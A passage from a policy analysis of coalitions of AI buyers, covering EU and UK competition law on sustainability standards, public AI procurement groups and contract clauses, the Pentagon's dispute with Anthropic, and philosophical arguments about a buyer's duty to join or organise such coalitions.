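Competitors can also agree on a sustainability standard, such as a rule to buy only from suppliers that pay a living wage. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition if it meets six conditions. Suppose a group of banks adopts a standard of using only AI models whose developers allow independent evaluation and report serious incidents.

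1. **The process is transparent and open to all interested competitors.** The banks would have to publish their drafts and let any other bank take part, including one that wants a weaker standard.
2. **Companies that do not want to take part have no obligation to comply.** Other banks must stay free to buy from a developer that refuses the standard. Evaluator access leaves their choices alone, but a rule that no customer may receive a model for sixty days would take away an option they might want.
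3. **Members may bind themselves to the standard but must stay free to exceed it.** One bank could insist on stricter tests. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls the permission for binding standards a "step change".
4. **Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.** They do not need to know each other's AI budgets or renewal dates. If the coalition wants contracts to end at about the same time, an independent organiser should collect the dates and keep them confidential.
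5. **Everyone has fair access to the result.** Banks must be able to join later, and the evaluation should not cost so much that only the largest developers can afford it.
6. **Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the members have no more than 20% of any affected market.** If AI made up 2% of the banks' costs and the standard made it 10% more expensive, their total costs would rise by 0.2%.

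A standard that fails to meet one of these conditions is not presumed illegal. In an example that resembles an AI coalition, clothing brands and shops with 85% of EU sales agree to sell only clothes from producers that pay minimum wages. The Commission finds no breach, mainly because the effect on prices is close to zero. By the same reasoning, safety conditions that cost little may never need the second step of Article 101, however many buyers adopt them, but costly ones, such as long delays, probably would.

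### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The Commission defines sustainable development broadly, as meeting today's needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Its examples of sustainability objectives include human rights, animal welfare, healthy food and "resilient infrastructure and innovation", and it says the list is not complete. A catastrophe caused by AI could prevent future generations from meeting their needs.

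On the other hand, the definition is about how society uses its resources, and the Commission takes its examples largely from goals the United Nations adopted in 2015. An official might also worry that if AI safety qualifies, so does every agreement about dangerous products. Colangelo (2024) reads the chapter as cautiously confirming the Commission's traditional position, with some room for broader benefits. The wording still favours including catastrophic AI risk, since the list includes animal welfare, which has a weaker connection to future generations' needs.

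The sustainability label matters less than it seems, because any agreement can be assessed under the second step of Article 101, whatever its purpose. The label mainly gives the agreement access to the safe harbour and makes it harder for an authority to treat it as a restriction by object. Without the label, the banks' agreement would fall under the chapter on ordinary standards, where open participation and fair access are also relevant.

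### Whose benefits count

The third requirement of the second step, a fair share for consumers, is harder for an AI coalition to meet. If an agreement raises prices or worsens a service, the customers it harms must receive benefits at least as large as the harm. The Commission accepts three kinds of benefit. Customers may get a better product, such as a banking assistant that makes fewer mistakes. They may value the effect of their purchase on other people, and a survey of what they would pay can measure that value. Or they may share in a collective benefit to society as a whole.

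Collective benefits count only as far as they reach the customers who bear the cost. Cleaner fuel improves the air that the drivers paying more for it breathe, so that benefit counts. Europeans who pay more for sustainable cotton do not live where it grows, so the cleaner land and water there count only if those buyers are willing to pay for them.

Catastrophic AI risk is closer to the air example than to the cotton example, because everybody is exposed to it. Suppose the banks have 20 million customers, a strict standard costs each customer €4 a year, and a catastrophe would cause each of them €1 million in harm. The customers are fully compensated if the standard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 250,000. The benefit to the other eight billion people does not count under the law, but the banks do not need it to show that their customers are compensated.

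However, the banks would have to prove the reduction. The Commission requires benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable", and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 250,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened. Where numbers are unavailable, the Commission accepts other evidence, as long as the benefit to the customers is clear and not marginal. It gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic bodies, so a report from a government's AI safety institute would help the banks more than their own estimate. The Commission also warns that when a benefit is spread over a large part of society, the customers are less likely to make up a substantial part of those who receive it. A strict official could use that warning against the banks, even though each customer's share would be large enough.

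Two further limits affect the design of a coalition. First, an agreement isn't necessary if the law already requires the same thing. The EU's AI Act requires testing and security, so the coalition would have to ask for substantially more, such as evaluators who can publish their findings. Second, the Commission expects that an agreement will need wide participation to produce collective benefits. If only two of ten washing machine makers drop their polluting machines, customers can buy such machines from the other eight. A coalition of AI buyers can answer this concern well if its condition is indivisible, meaning that a developer can't meet it for some customers without meeting it for all.

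The Commission also accepts that companies may need an agreement to prevent free-riding, at least at first, which should help a buyer coalition.

### The UK's allowance for climate agreements

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a rule very similar to Article 101. In October 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on how this rule applies to environmental agreements. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), the CMA did not want to deter companies from lawful cooperation.

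For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the product. If it treated AI safety the same way, the banks in the example could count about 69 million people instead of 20 million. With the same figures in pounds, the required reduction in risk would fall from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 860,000. The banks still could not measure a reduction that small, so better evidence would help them more than the wider allowance.

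The allowance does not currently cover AI, because the guidance deals only with environmental agreements. Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* lists the CMA's reasons for the allowance as the size of the climate risk, public concern about it, and binding national and international commitments. Supporters of extending the allowance to AI could make a serious case that the first two reasons apply, but would struggle with the third, since the UK has a legal target for greenhouse gas emissions and nothing comparable for catastrophic AI risk.

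A precise treaty would also help in the EU. The Commission treats agreements as outside Article 101 if they only make companies and their suppliers comply with clear requirements in a binding international treaty that a government has failed to enforce fully.

### What regulators have told groups of buyers

Companies can ask a regulator about a plan before they carry it out. The Commission's first letter on a sustainability agreement, in July 2025, concerned port operators that wanted to buy electric container carriers together. Most ports use diesel carriers because electric ones cost more and their chargers are incompatible. The operators planned to pool part of their future demand and set minimum technical specifications, which is similar to an advance market commitment. *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?* (Claude, Fearns and colleagues, 2025) reports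 that the Commission agreed to the plan on three conditions: the operators can still buy independently, pooled demand is capped, and they share only essential information. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) reports that the answer took about seven months and lists AI among the industries that might now ask for similar letters.

The CMA had published four opinions by the end of January 2026.

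| Group | What the buyers planned |
|---|---|
| Fairtrade Foundation | Retailers would give producers more secure orders, so that they could invest in sustainable methods |
| WWF-UK | Supermarkets would ask their suppliers to set climate targets |
| Builders Merchants Federation | Members would use one preferred platform for data on suppliers' environmental and social records |
| Landscape Enterprise Networks | Food companies, water companies and councils would jointly pay farmers for environmental work |

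The Fairtrade plan (Hills and Wilks, 2024) resembles an offer of longer contracts to developers that accept a safety condition. The Builders Merchants Federation's platform is similar to a shared security review. The federation would only recommend the platform to its members (Ashurst, *CMA's informal opinion on ESG supply chain initiative*, 2025), and the questionnaire would be open to rival providers (CMA, *Informal guidance on Builders Merchants Federation's supply chain initiative*, 2025). The CMA did not expect to take action against the initiative.

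The farming scheme is the most discouraging precedent. Its buyers, including Nestlé and Diageo, work through a consultancy called 3Keel, and the pilots had paid more than £21 million to over 350 farmers. CMA (2026) records that 3Keel tells buyers how many others are funding a measure but withholds their names until they sign contracts. Even so, in its *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme*, the CMA left the companies to judge for themselves whether their joint purchasing was legal. Macfarlanes asked in *Narrowing the LENs* whether this was a missed opportunity. An AI coalition should not count on the CMA to settle the question, since it would not do so for an environmental scheme.

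The Dutch authority, the ACM, was once more liberal than the Commission, but in 2023 it announced that it would bring its guidance into line with the Commission's, as Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* reported. The ACM still advises groups of buyers. Ashurst's *Environmental Joint Purchasing* (2026) describes the ACM's opinion of 12 January 2026 on a joint purchasing plan.

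These opinions give limited protection. The CMA relies on the facts the companies supply and does not check them with others in the market. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* points out that an opinion does not stop foreign regulators from imposing fines or private parties from suing.

### Complying on both sides of the Atlantic

Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) warns chemicals and metals companies that the risks of joint environmental and social projects now differ between the US and Europe. An AI coalition would face the same problem, and neither system is stricter on every point.

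| Issue | Stricter side | What the coalition should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | US | Let each member decide privately whether to leave a developer |
| Price | US | Negotiate only the safety condition |
| Separate talks on agreed terms | EU and UK | Use one negotiator, who tells the developer that it represents the members |
| Market share | EU | Stay below 15% in both markets or pay for a detailed legal assessment |
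| Openness | EU | Admit any interested buyer and publish the drafts |

Open participation conflicts with the US reason for excluding cloud companies that sell their own models. The coalition could let these companies comment on drafts but not vote, though a European authority might ask whether that was open enough.

Organisers who run a binding boycott in Europe and only publish a standard in America could still face US antitrust law. It can cover conduct abroad that directly and substantially harms American exporters, and the leading developers are American. A purely European member might escape for lack of jurisdiction, as several foreign defendants in X's lawsuit did, but a multinational bank with a New York office probably would not.

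The safest course is therefore to follow the US rule on refusals to buy in every jurisdiction, although this makes the coalition much weaker. If members cannot promise each other that they will leave, a developer may put the chance of their leaving at 10% instead of 50%, and the coalition would have to be five times as large to have the same effect. Even then, to secure a condition that cost the hypothetical developer $20 million, such as better incident reporting, the coalition would need to account for only 0.8% of the developer's revenue.

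## Existing groups that buy AI on shared terms

Most groups that already buy AI on shared terms are made up of public bodies. They ask suppliers mainly about bias, privacy and accuracy, and very little about how frontier developers train, test or secure their models.

### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff at the city of San José in California asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and used data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. The GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* reports that other agencies had the same trouble, so about 50 of them met that November and formed a group. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to make it an independent non-profit, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). The public list in the City of San José's *Join the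 Coalition* includes Los Angeles County and the Live Oak Cemetery District. Companies can also join, but not participate in activities that may involve procurement.

The coalition gives agencies two main documents to use with suppliers. The AI FactSheet has 23 open questions about a product, such as what data the supplier trained it on and how well it performs. The vendor agreement is a set of terms agencies can add to contracts. A supplier that accepts it must have a plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur, and give the agency a way to monitor and audit the system. Suppliers that join the coalition's registry also pledge to complete a FactSheet for every AI system they intend to sell to government.

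*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. It also reports that hundreds of suppliers have used the form, presumably by sending it directly to individual agencies. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3. Sixteen suppliers got the top score for their answers on what the product is for. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that named a performance measure but gave no number.

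Suppliers have several reasons to give vague answers on their FactSheets. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so some suppliers treat them as advertising. Others fear that competitors will read their answers or obtain them under public records laws. Many build their products on another company's model and do not know how that company trained it. The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge the answers.

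At least two US cities have rejected or stopped paying for a product because of concerns about AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. One manager rejected a product because the supplier called basic information about its performance "proprietary". Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But each city acted alone, and many other purchases went ahead even though the supplier did not meet the city's standards. The manager's city required AI reviews, whereas reviewers in some other cities could not block a purchase.

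Many purchases never reach a reviewer. City employees can often buy cheap tools with a government payment card and accept the supplier's terms as they stand. Agencies also acquire AI without choosing it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes suppliers adding AI features without being asked.

### The EU's model clauses

A group of public purchasers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* has a full version for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and a lighter one for other systems. Under the full version, the supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet agreed levels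 of accuracy and security.

These requirements closely follow the EU's AI Act, so a supplier of a high-risk system that accepts the clauses promises little beyond what the Act already requires or will require later. But a contract lets the purchaser enforce the duties itself. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and says it mostly tightened the references to the Act.

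Public bodies can choose whether to use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which carries a disclaimer that the text is a working document and not an official position. There is little evidence of uptake. The lawyer Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses are fast becoming a source of good practice for private contracts too, but that is one practitioner's impression.

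### Shared contracts among US states

American states often buy through a cooperative contract, in which one state negotiates terms that other states and local governments can adopt. The largest programme is NASPO ValuePoint, run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, examined more than 600 state AI contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. More than four in five had gone through ValuePoint.

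Including or omitting a good clause in one of these contracts could therefore affect dozens of governments. Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida.

| Subject of the provision | Share of all provisions | Average number per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard legal terms | 77% | 13.5 |
| Transparency, including audits | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 0.5 |
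| Fairness and accountability | 2.4% | 0.4 |

Leaving safeguards out of a contract can lead to serious harm. Michigan's contract for an automated unemployment system had no meaningful provision for independent audits or bias testing. Between 2013 and 2015, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud.

States have had more success with prices. In July 2026 California announced that its departments could buy Claude at a 50% discount (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). More shared contracts are coming. Sourcewell, a Minnesota-based purchasing cooperative, asked for proposals in 2026 for an AI contract open to thousands of public bodies in the United States and Canada. ValuePoint's new cloud and software contracts took effect in September 2026 and run until 2036, according to NASPO.

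### Why the terms stop at the product

The next table compares the usual terms in public contracts with the conditions that a coalition concerned about frontier AI would want.

| Subject | Usual terms in public contracts | Conditions on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the agency's data and report breaches | Protect model weights from theft |
| Testing | Measure accuracy and bias in the intended use | Test for dangerous capabilities, including in unreleased models |
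| Incidents | Report and fix failures of the service | Report serious incidents involving any of the developer's models |
| Stopping | Let the agency suspend or end its own use | Halt training or withdraw a model when it meets agreed criteria |

Agencies can check some of the usual terms by using the product, whereas most of the frontier conditions need an evaluator inside the developer.

The agencies also spend too little to win expensive conditions. The median contract in EPIC's data was worth about $1 million, and the average contract lasted seven years. If each of the GovAI Coalition's 900 agencies had a contract like that, together they would spend roughly $130 million a year. In the earlier examples, a coalition needed $80 million of yearly spending to win a $20 million condition and $2 billion to win a $500 million one. The agencies' total would exceed the first threshold, but their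 money goes to many suppliers and only part of it reaches a frontier developer.

Many agencies have no contract with the developer of the AI model they use. Suppose a city buys software for reviewing building permits from a company with 30 employees, which built it on an OpenAI model. The company can promise to protect the city's files, but it cannot promise that OpenAI will protect the model's weights. If the city insisted, the company would have to refuse or sign a commitment it could not meet. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public purchasers, warns that unrealistic demands can make negotiations drag on or fail.

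Procurement officials also have a narrower job than a safety coalition would, because nobody has asked them to reduce the risk of a catastrophe in an AI company's research laboratory. They have to find a product that works for their agency at a reasonable price, and residents will blame them if a chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits.

### What public purchasers can do that companies cannot

A legislature can order every agency in its state to apply the same purchasing condition, such as a ban on buying models from developers that keep out independent evaluators. The agencies would not need an assurance contract, because none could opt out and leave the sacrifice to the others.

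Public bodies also have some protection from competition law. In Parker v. Brown (1943), the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own acts. Cities share this immunity only when they carry out a state policy to limit competition, but a 1984 law protects local governments from antitrust damages even when they lack immunity. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in FENIN v Commission (2006) that Spanish public health bodies were not acting as businesses when they bought supplies for a free health service, so EU competition law did not cover those purchases.

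A group of states could therefore agree to refuse a developer's products with much less fear of a lawsuit for triple damages, although a joint refusal is the riskiest design for private companies. Private members would not automatically share the states' protection. In the US, they would generally have to show that the state had clearly authorised the arrangement and actively supervised it.

### What limits public purchasers

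Public purchasers, unlike private companies, have to treat bidders equally. EU law also requires the conditions of a public contract to relate to what the authority is buying. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch province buying coffee machines could favour fair-trade coffee, but could not require bidders to show that they were socially responsible businesses in general.

By the same reasoning, a European city could probably ask how a developer had tested the model the city was buying, but it would find it much harder to justify a condition about models the developer uses only internally. So public purchasers may be unable to impose the company-wide conditions a safety coalition most needs, even though they are exempt from much of competition law.

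National policy can also override a local boycott. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, now Myanmar, because of the military government's abuses. Congress then passed its own sanctions. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it interfered with the federal policy. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, courts might strike down stricter state purchasing rules for the same reason.

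The US government is considering shared terms that would reduce a developer's control over its models. In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a standard AI clause. The draft would let the government use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose" and restrict when a system may refuse a request, as quoted in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* adds that contractors would have to follow "Unbiased AI Principles", and those who failed could lose the contract and have to pay for the system's removal. EPIC and other groups object that the draft does not define neutrality, so an administration could use the clause to push developers towards its own politics.

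### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had already demanded similar freedom from Anthropic, giving it a deadline in February 2026 to make Claude available for all "lawful purposes", according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work without restrictions.

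In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. In September a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported.

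The Pentagon carried out its threat, and Anthropic still did not give in. A coalition that wanted more safety might meet the same resistance from a developer that objected to its condition on principle. The appeals court's majority also took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Any agency that relies on a model has a similar reason to oppose a rule that could force the developer to withdraw that model.

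### Private groups

Companies in several industries have agreed on questions to ask AI suppliers. In 2021 Walmart, Nike, General Motors and other large employers launched the Data & Trust Alliance with a 55-question assessment of bias in hiring software. The Coalition for Health AI has published a model card, a standard summary of a medical AI tool's purpose, training data and known risks. In 2024 FS-ISAC, a group through which banks share information about cyberattacks, issued a guide to assessing suppliers of generative AI.

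These documents resemble the GovAI FactSheet, and none of them commits a member to refuse a supplier that gives poor answers. The Coalition for Health AI is also only partly a group of buyers, because Microsoft and Google helped found it alongside hospitals. Having AI suppliers among its founders gives the coalition technical expertise but would make it a poor organiser of a boycott.

American hospitals come closer to buying as a group. Most use purchasing organisations such as Vizient and Premier, which negotiate prices for thousands of members. These organisations could add a safety condition to their AI contracts, but suppliers pay them fees that usually depend on sales, so they would lose income by turning away a popular developer.

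### Proposals for acting together

A Just Security article published during the Pentagon dispute argued that OpenAI and Google should join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's terms, since only a few companies make frontier models and the Pentagon could not easily replace them all. Such joint action by sellers has the same logic as a buyer coalition, but the antitrust risk would be greater because direct competitors would be agreeing on the terms of a sale.

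Kim and Kesari propose that states write shared AI clauses through a NASPO working group, and they think the group could finish within 12 months. The clauses would cover data, bias testing, explanations of high-risk decisions, breaches and performance. Suppliers would have to complete a fact sheet to win a contract and again to renew it, under the rule "no test, no renewal". The proposal covers the systems that states buy and sets no conditions on frontier development.

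Some suppliers told Kuehnert's team that the FactSheet should let them pick the underlying model from a standard list. States could use that change to extend the FactSheet to frontier developers. The working group could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each to complete one sheet about their models, including whether independent evaluators can examine the models they use internally. The 30-person permit company would then only have to name its model. If the developer's answers were poor, states could decline to renew contracts for products built on that model, which would give the company a reason to press the developer or switch to another developer.

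A state could try this under ValuePoint's new contracts before 2036, because each state that joins signs its own addendum and can negotiate extra terms.

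## Whether a powerless buyer has a duty to join or organise

A firm can lose money by joining a coalition and still have a moral duty to join. Philosophers have debated duties of this kind since at least 1970, mostly using examples about bystanders, shoppers and climate change.

### The argument

Someone who thinks that a powerless buyer ought to help form a coalition could argue as follows:

1. A buyer acting alone cannot change what the supplier does.
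2. Enough buyers acting together could change it.
3. The harm they could prevent is grave.
4. Helping to form a group costs each buyer little compared with that harm.
5. Each buyer therefore ought to do its part in bringing the group about.

Stephanie Collins defended the general form of this argument in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). Collins doubts that individuals can have a duty to do something only a group could do, but argues that they can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group, which then has the duty to act.

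This conclusion does not require a buyer to boycott the supplier alone. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, imagines three friends who find a broken-down car that takes all three of them to push. Two dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has no duty to push alone, but can still try to persuade the others or offer to push if they will. Lawford-Smith thinks people have duties to take such steps, and to act first once enough others are willing.

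These philosophers mostly write about individuals, but companies can have duties too if Collins is right that a group needs a procedure for making decisions in order to have duties. On Collins's account, an employee who chooses a company's suppliers should use that job to help the company do its duty.

### Whether one buyer makes no difference

A single buyer can sometimes make a difference. Suppose a shop orders T-shirts from a sweatshop 100 at a time, so only every hundredth sale triggers a new order. A shopper who does not know how many shirts the shop has sold has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 shirts, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more shirt.

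The philosopher Shelly Kagan has used thresholds like this to analyse the harm one shopper does. In *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith replies that refusing to buy one T-shirt usually has too little expected benefit to be a duty.

The T-shirt calculation also assumes that any purchase could be the one that triggers the shop's next order. If a supplier will change its conduct only when several hundred customers leave, and nobody else is leaving, one customer's departure has almost no chance of changing it. A buyer is therefore powerless largely because other buyers are not acting, and forming a group could change that.

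### Whether buyers together can have a duty

Virginia Held's paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) describes seven strangers in a subway car. One attacks another, and the other five watch for five minutes until the victim dies. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but any two would very probably have succeeded. Held holds the five responsible for failing to act as a group.

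In other emergencies people may first have to agree on what to do. Held thinks they can then be responsible for failing to organise, even if none of them is responsible for failing to take the action an organised group should have taken. Buyers are usually in this position, because they have to decide what to demand and how to check that they have got it.

Lawford-Smith denies that an unorganised group can have any duty. Suppose a cattle farm will close if fewer than 60% of its regular customers order this month. By coincidence, so many of them fall ill or travel that the farm closes. The customers' behaviour closed the farm, but they were not able to close it, because they had no way of trying to do so as a group. If nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, these customers had no duty to close the farm, however much good the closure did.

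Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, replies that an unorganised group can have a duty if it could organise itself, and that this duty gives its members a reason to do so. In the same way, a borrower with no cash still has to repay a loan if the money is in the bank.

In *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) accepts that people can have joint duties, but only under two conditions. They must face a problem they can solve only together, and enough of them must conclude, after thinking conscientiously, that the same joint action is best. Buyers who disagree about what to demand do not yet meet the second condition. In *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, Schwenkenbecher explains that once people have a joint duty, each must help establish and promote the joint effort.

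This dispute makes little difference to what a buyer should do now. Lawford-Smith and Wringe agree that individuals ought to organise, and disagree only about whether this is because the whole group has a duty. Their views differ more on whom to blame afterwards.

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, imagines a subway passenger who calls the police and begs the others to help a victim, but nobody does. Blaming every member for the group's failure would be unfair to this passenger. Schmid answers that the group failed, but the blame belongs to those who refused. Lawford-Smith holds that each passenger who refused to cooperate did wrong, but nobody controlled whether the victim lived. Lawford-Smith accepts that this rules out calling the victim's suffering "avoidable". Such a lack of control is hard to believe of five people in a subway car, but more plausible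 of thousands of companies that have never been in contact.

A buyer is also not to blame if it had no reason to know about a supplier's conduct. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, describes a person trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people in the world failed to lift it, but Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

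### Harm that buyers help to pay for

Unlike the subway passengers, who are watching a murder, buyers often face only a risk of harm. Lawford-Smith discusses the idea that imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results. For example, a shopper might be wrong to endanger other people's basic rights for a luxury. The argument then depends less on proof that a disaster will occur, but buyers still need good reason to believe the risk is serious.

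Unlike bystanders, buyers are also connected to the harm because they pay the supplier. Elizabeth Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, argues that people likely to contribute to an injustice have a duty to take precautions now, including by organising. Buyers therefore have a stronger reason to act than bystanders who could only help.

### The cost of a believable signal

Whether joining demands too much to be a duty depends partly on how one measures the sacrifice. If each person has a fixed budget for doing good, as the philosopher Jan Narveson suggests, a boycott uses up the same share of that budget whatever it achieves. Robert Goodin instead compares the sacrifice with the good at stake. Lawford-Smith uses Goodin's approach to argue that refusing to buy can be a duty even if the lost sale has no effect on the supplier, because the refusal may persuade other people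 that they would not be acting alone.

The refusal has to be believable to have that effect. Lawford-Smith imagines meeting someone whose T-shirt bears a promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions, then finding activists round the corner giving the shirts away. Wearing one is then very weak evidence of commitment. Signals that require some sacrifice are better evidence, but nobody can have a duty to send one that requires too much. Lawford-Smith therefore recommends moderately demanding signals, such as publicly buying only from ethical producers. Buying from a better supplier is usually a clearer signal than not buying from a worse one, because people seldom notice what someone has not bought.

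Signalling could be worthwhile even if nobody else has signalled yet, because many others may be staying quiet only because they think nobody would join them. Lawford-Smith gives a different answer to the objection that signalling is pointless if nobody else will do it, which is that people can signal without anyone's help and that it often requires very little of them. This is a weaker reason because it does not show that the signal will achieve anything.

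### Three buyers of AI

The strength of a buyer's duty depends largely on the buyer's chance of being decisive. Let *V* be the value to everyone of a safety condition for AI, *q* how much a buyer's action raises the chance of winning it, and *c* the cost to the buyer. On a simple version of Goodin's approach, the buyer has good moral reason to act when *q·V* is greater than *c*.

In the earlier free-riding example, joining cost the firm $200,000 and made financial sense only if its chance of being decisive was above one in five. If the condition is worth $1 billion to everyone combined, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough to justify the same cost morally. The $1 billion and the other numbers below are invented.

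Suppose a large bank could found a coalition for $2 million, and doing so would raise the chance of winning the condition by five percentage points. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the bank has a strong duty to try. It can pay staff to draft the condition and invite other banks, which smaller buyers may be unable to do. Held also thinks that members of a group can bear very different shares of responsibility, and an inactive bank would bear a large one.

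The bank's managers might object that they would be spending shareholders' money. That is a reason to keep the cost reasonable, but it cannot excuse the bank entirely, because then no company with shareholders would ever have a duty to anyone else.

Suppose a small firm is invited to join a coalition that has 95 of the 100 members it needs, and joining costs the firm $20,000. The firm is decisive only if exactly four others join. The next table assumes that each of the others has a 50% chance of joining.

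| Other firms still deciding | Chance that exactly four join | Expected benefit if the firm joins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | $205 million |
| 20 | 0.46% | $4.6 million |
| 50 | About 1 in 5 billion | 20 cents |

The small firm has a strong reason to join if ten or twenty other firms are still deciding, but if fifty are, the coalition will almost certainly succeed without it. Being near the threshold therefore strengthens the duty only while the outcome is in doubt.

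However, the last row assumes that the firm knows how likely the others are to join. If it has no idea and treats every number of new members from 0 to 50 as equally likely, its chance of being decisive is 1 in 51 and the expected benefit is about $20 million. A firm should therefore be fairly sure that the others will join before it uses their willingness as a reason to stay out. A pledge that binds only if enough others join also strengthens the duty, because the firm pays little if the coalition fails.

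A firm may owe its share out of fairness even if its joining would certainly not be decisive. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' cooperation should accept the same restrictions. Robert Nozick objected that people cannot put someone in their debt by providing a benefit nobody asked for. His objection is less convincing when applied to a firm that wants the coalition to succeed and stays out only to save $20,000.

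A firm with no coalition to join could spend $5,000 of staff time asking its trade association and its AI supplier about the condition. If that raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $10,000, so the firm should make the effort. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, and at 1 in 10 million the expected benefit is only $100. The firm's duty is therefore weaker and less certain than the bank's.

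A powerless buyer can fulfil this duty by saying publicly what it wants from AI developers and asking whether other firms would share the cost of an auditor. In the United States, it should avoid offering to stop buying if its competitors do the same, since a court could treat the offer as evidence of an illegal agreement. If nobody responds, the firm has done nothing wrong, like Schmid's passenger who asked for help and got none. It should try again if circumstances change, for example if a serious accident makes other firms more willing.

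### Membership as an excuse

A firm could also join a coalition, put the logo on its website and carry on buying as before. Lawford-Smith warns that signals that are too easy to send may never lead to collective action. Membership would then resemble a renewable energy certificate from an old wind farm, which improves the buyer's record without changing the supply. Membership could even do harm if employees and customers stopped asking questions because they thought the firm was dealing with the problem.

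A member that has promised to leave its supplier only when enough others join can keep buying until then and still be sincere, as long as it would leave if the others were ready. It probably would if it has paid a deposit and tested a second supplier, but probably not if it has just signed a five-year contract with a minimum spend.

Defenders of the duty to join can reply that it includes leaving a group that does not work. Lawford-Smith notes that people may have duties to reform and check existing groups as well as to join them. If a firm should belong to a coalition because the coalition can do good, the firm no longer has that reason to stay once the coalition cannot.

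Members will find it hard to know when that has happened. A coalition may need years to recruit enough buyers, and if it has exactly the number it needs, one departure could destroy it. A firm can also use principle as an excuse to leave and save the membership fee. A member could guard against both mistakes by writing down, when it joins, what it expects the group to achieve and by when. If the group falls short, the member should first try to change the rules. If that fails, it should leave publicly, because a silent departure gives the remaining members no reason to improve, and then put its effort into something better.

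The trade unions that walked out of the talks that led to the Fair Labor Association wanted monitors who were independent of the brands. The Worker Rights Consortium later provided such monitors.
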